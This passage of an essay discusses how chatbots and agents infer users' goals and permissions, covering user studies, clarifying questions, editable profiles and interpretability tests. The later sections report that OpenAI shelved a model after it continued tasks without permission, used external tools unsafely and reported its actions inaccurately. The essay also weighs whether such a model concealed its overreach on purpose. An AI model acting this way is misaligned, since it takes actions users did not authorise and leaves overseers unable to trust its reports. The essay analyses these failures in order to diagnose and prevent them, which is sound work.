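People may also remove true inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. A separate program had drawn these from the text of their past conversations, so the ratings don't measure what ChatGPT had inferred internally. Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate. They were uncomfortable with 37, of which they considered 22 inaccurate and 15 accurate. If they had deleted all 37, about 41% of the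 deletions would have removed an inference they considered accurate.

A developer who treated deletions as corrections would therefore underestimate the system's accuracy. Separate buttons for "this is wrong" and "this is true, but don't use it" would avoid the confusion. Participants in the study wanted both options.

On a five-point scale, participants' average comfort was 3.75 with the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside services using it to act on participants' behalf. A record of what a user wants from each reply could be valuable to advertisers, especially if it shows when the user wants reassurance. Deleting the inferences after each chat would reduce the risk of advertisers using them, but would leave developers with less evidence for finding mistakes.

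### Asking the user

The chatbot could ask the user, "Would you like suggestions, or are you just showing me?" This works with any model and doesn't require access to activations. Her answer shows what she wants, provided she knows and answers honestly, but it doesn't show what the model had inferred. The model can then follow her answer even if its earlier guess was wrong.

A developer could check that guess too by reading it from the model's activations before the question appears and comparing it with the user's answer. The chatbot would have to ask a random sample of users, because asking only when it was unsure would select mostly difficult cases and make its inferences look less accurate than they are.

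Each question costs the user some time. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong reply and *c* the cost of being asked. If the answer reliably settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · L > c

Suppose a clarifying question takes the user ten seconds to answer and a wrong reply wastes a minute. If *p*, the probability that the chatbot has inferred the goal correctly, is 0.7, replying without asking wastes 18 seconds on average, so the chatbot should ask. If *p* is 0.9, it wastes six seconds, so the chatbot should reply at once. This calculation requires a well-calibrated model, because an overconfident one would ask too rarely. People may also differ in how they like to be asked. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three participants preferred having one adjustable profile for how the system draws out their preferences over choosing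 each technique separately, but three people are too few to show what most users would prefer.

Systems can also keep their inferences in an editable text profile. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a research assistant that lets users edit or switch off its inferences about them and its plans for the report. The assistant highlights where it has personalised the result. Users can see the profile, but the language model may still make assumptions that are not in it.

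A system may save a user's edit without changing what the user receives. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of recommendations, traces users' edits through the selection and ranking of items to test whether the edits affect the final list. A chatbot's developers would similarly need to trace whether edits affect its replies.

### What only developers can inspect

Chen et al. and Karny et al. used open models because they needed the activations, which users and outside researchers usually can't get from closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. With a closed model, they can change the prompt and compare replies. This tests the model's behaviour, but they can't tell whether a bad reply came from a wrong inference about the user's goal or from a failure to act on a correct one.

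Developers can read and change a model's activations and search its training data, as Anthropic did to find out why Claude answered English messages in Russian. Outsiders who see only the published result have to rely on the developer's tool and choice of cases. The developer could reduce this reliance by letting auditors try the tool on copies of the model with different planted assumptions, without telling them which assumption each copy has.

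### When an agent exceeds its permission

Inferred goals matter more when the model is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks with tools instead of only writing replies. An agent has to infer what the user permits as well as what she wants. Suppose the birdhouse's maker asks an agent to draft an advert, and the agent publishes it. The agent may have wrongly inferred that she had permitted this, or it may have inferred that she wanted only a draft and published the advert anyway.

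OpenAI encountered a problem of this kind with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The company shelved the release after internal tests, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report its actions accurately.

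These accounts describe what the model did, which fits two explanations. The model may have recognised that it had exceeded its permission and given inaccurate reports to conceal this, or it may have lost track of its actions and so reported them inaccurately.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain described the difficulty of balancing persistence with staying within scope. Training a model to persist could make it ignore limits it has inferred correctly, or make it interpret permission too generously. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, so we can't tell from the public accounts what went wrong.

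OpenAI could look for the inferred goal in the model's activations. In the birdhouse example, researchers would read the inferred permission just before the agent publishes the advert. They would then change it to "draft only", or strengthen it if it was already "draft only", and run the step again.

| Reading before the change | Result after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May publish | The agent stops | It had inferred the wrong permission |
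| May publish | The agent still publishes | It doesn't act on the permission, or the tool misread it |
| Draft only | The agent stops | It had inferred the right permission but gave it too little weight |
| Draft only | The agent still publishes | It ignores the permission, or the tool misread it |

The researchers would need the usual controls, including random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might stop the agent.

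The right remedy depends on why the agent went beyond what the user permitted. If it misunderstood her limits, it could ask her, "Shall I publish it?" If it understood them and ignored them, it might ignore her answer too, so the developer would need software outside the model that keeps the publishing tool locked until she approves.
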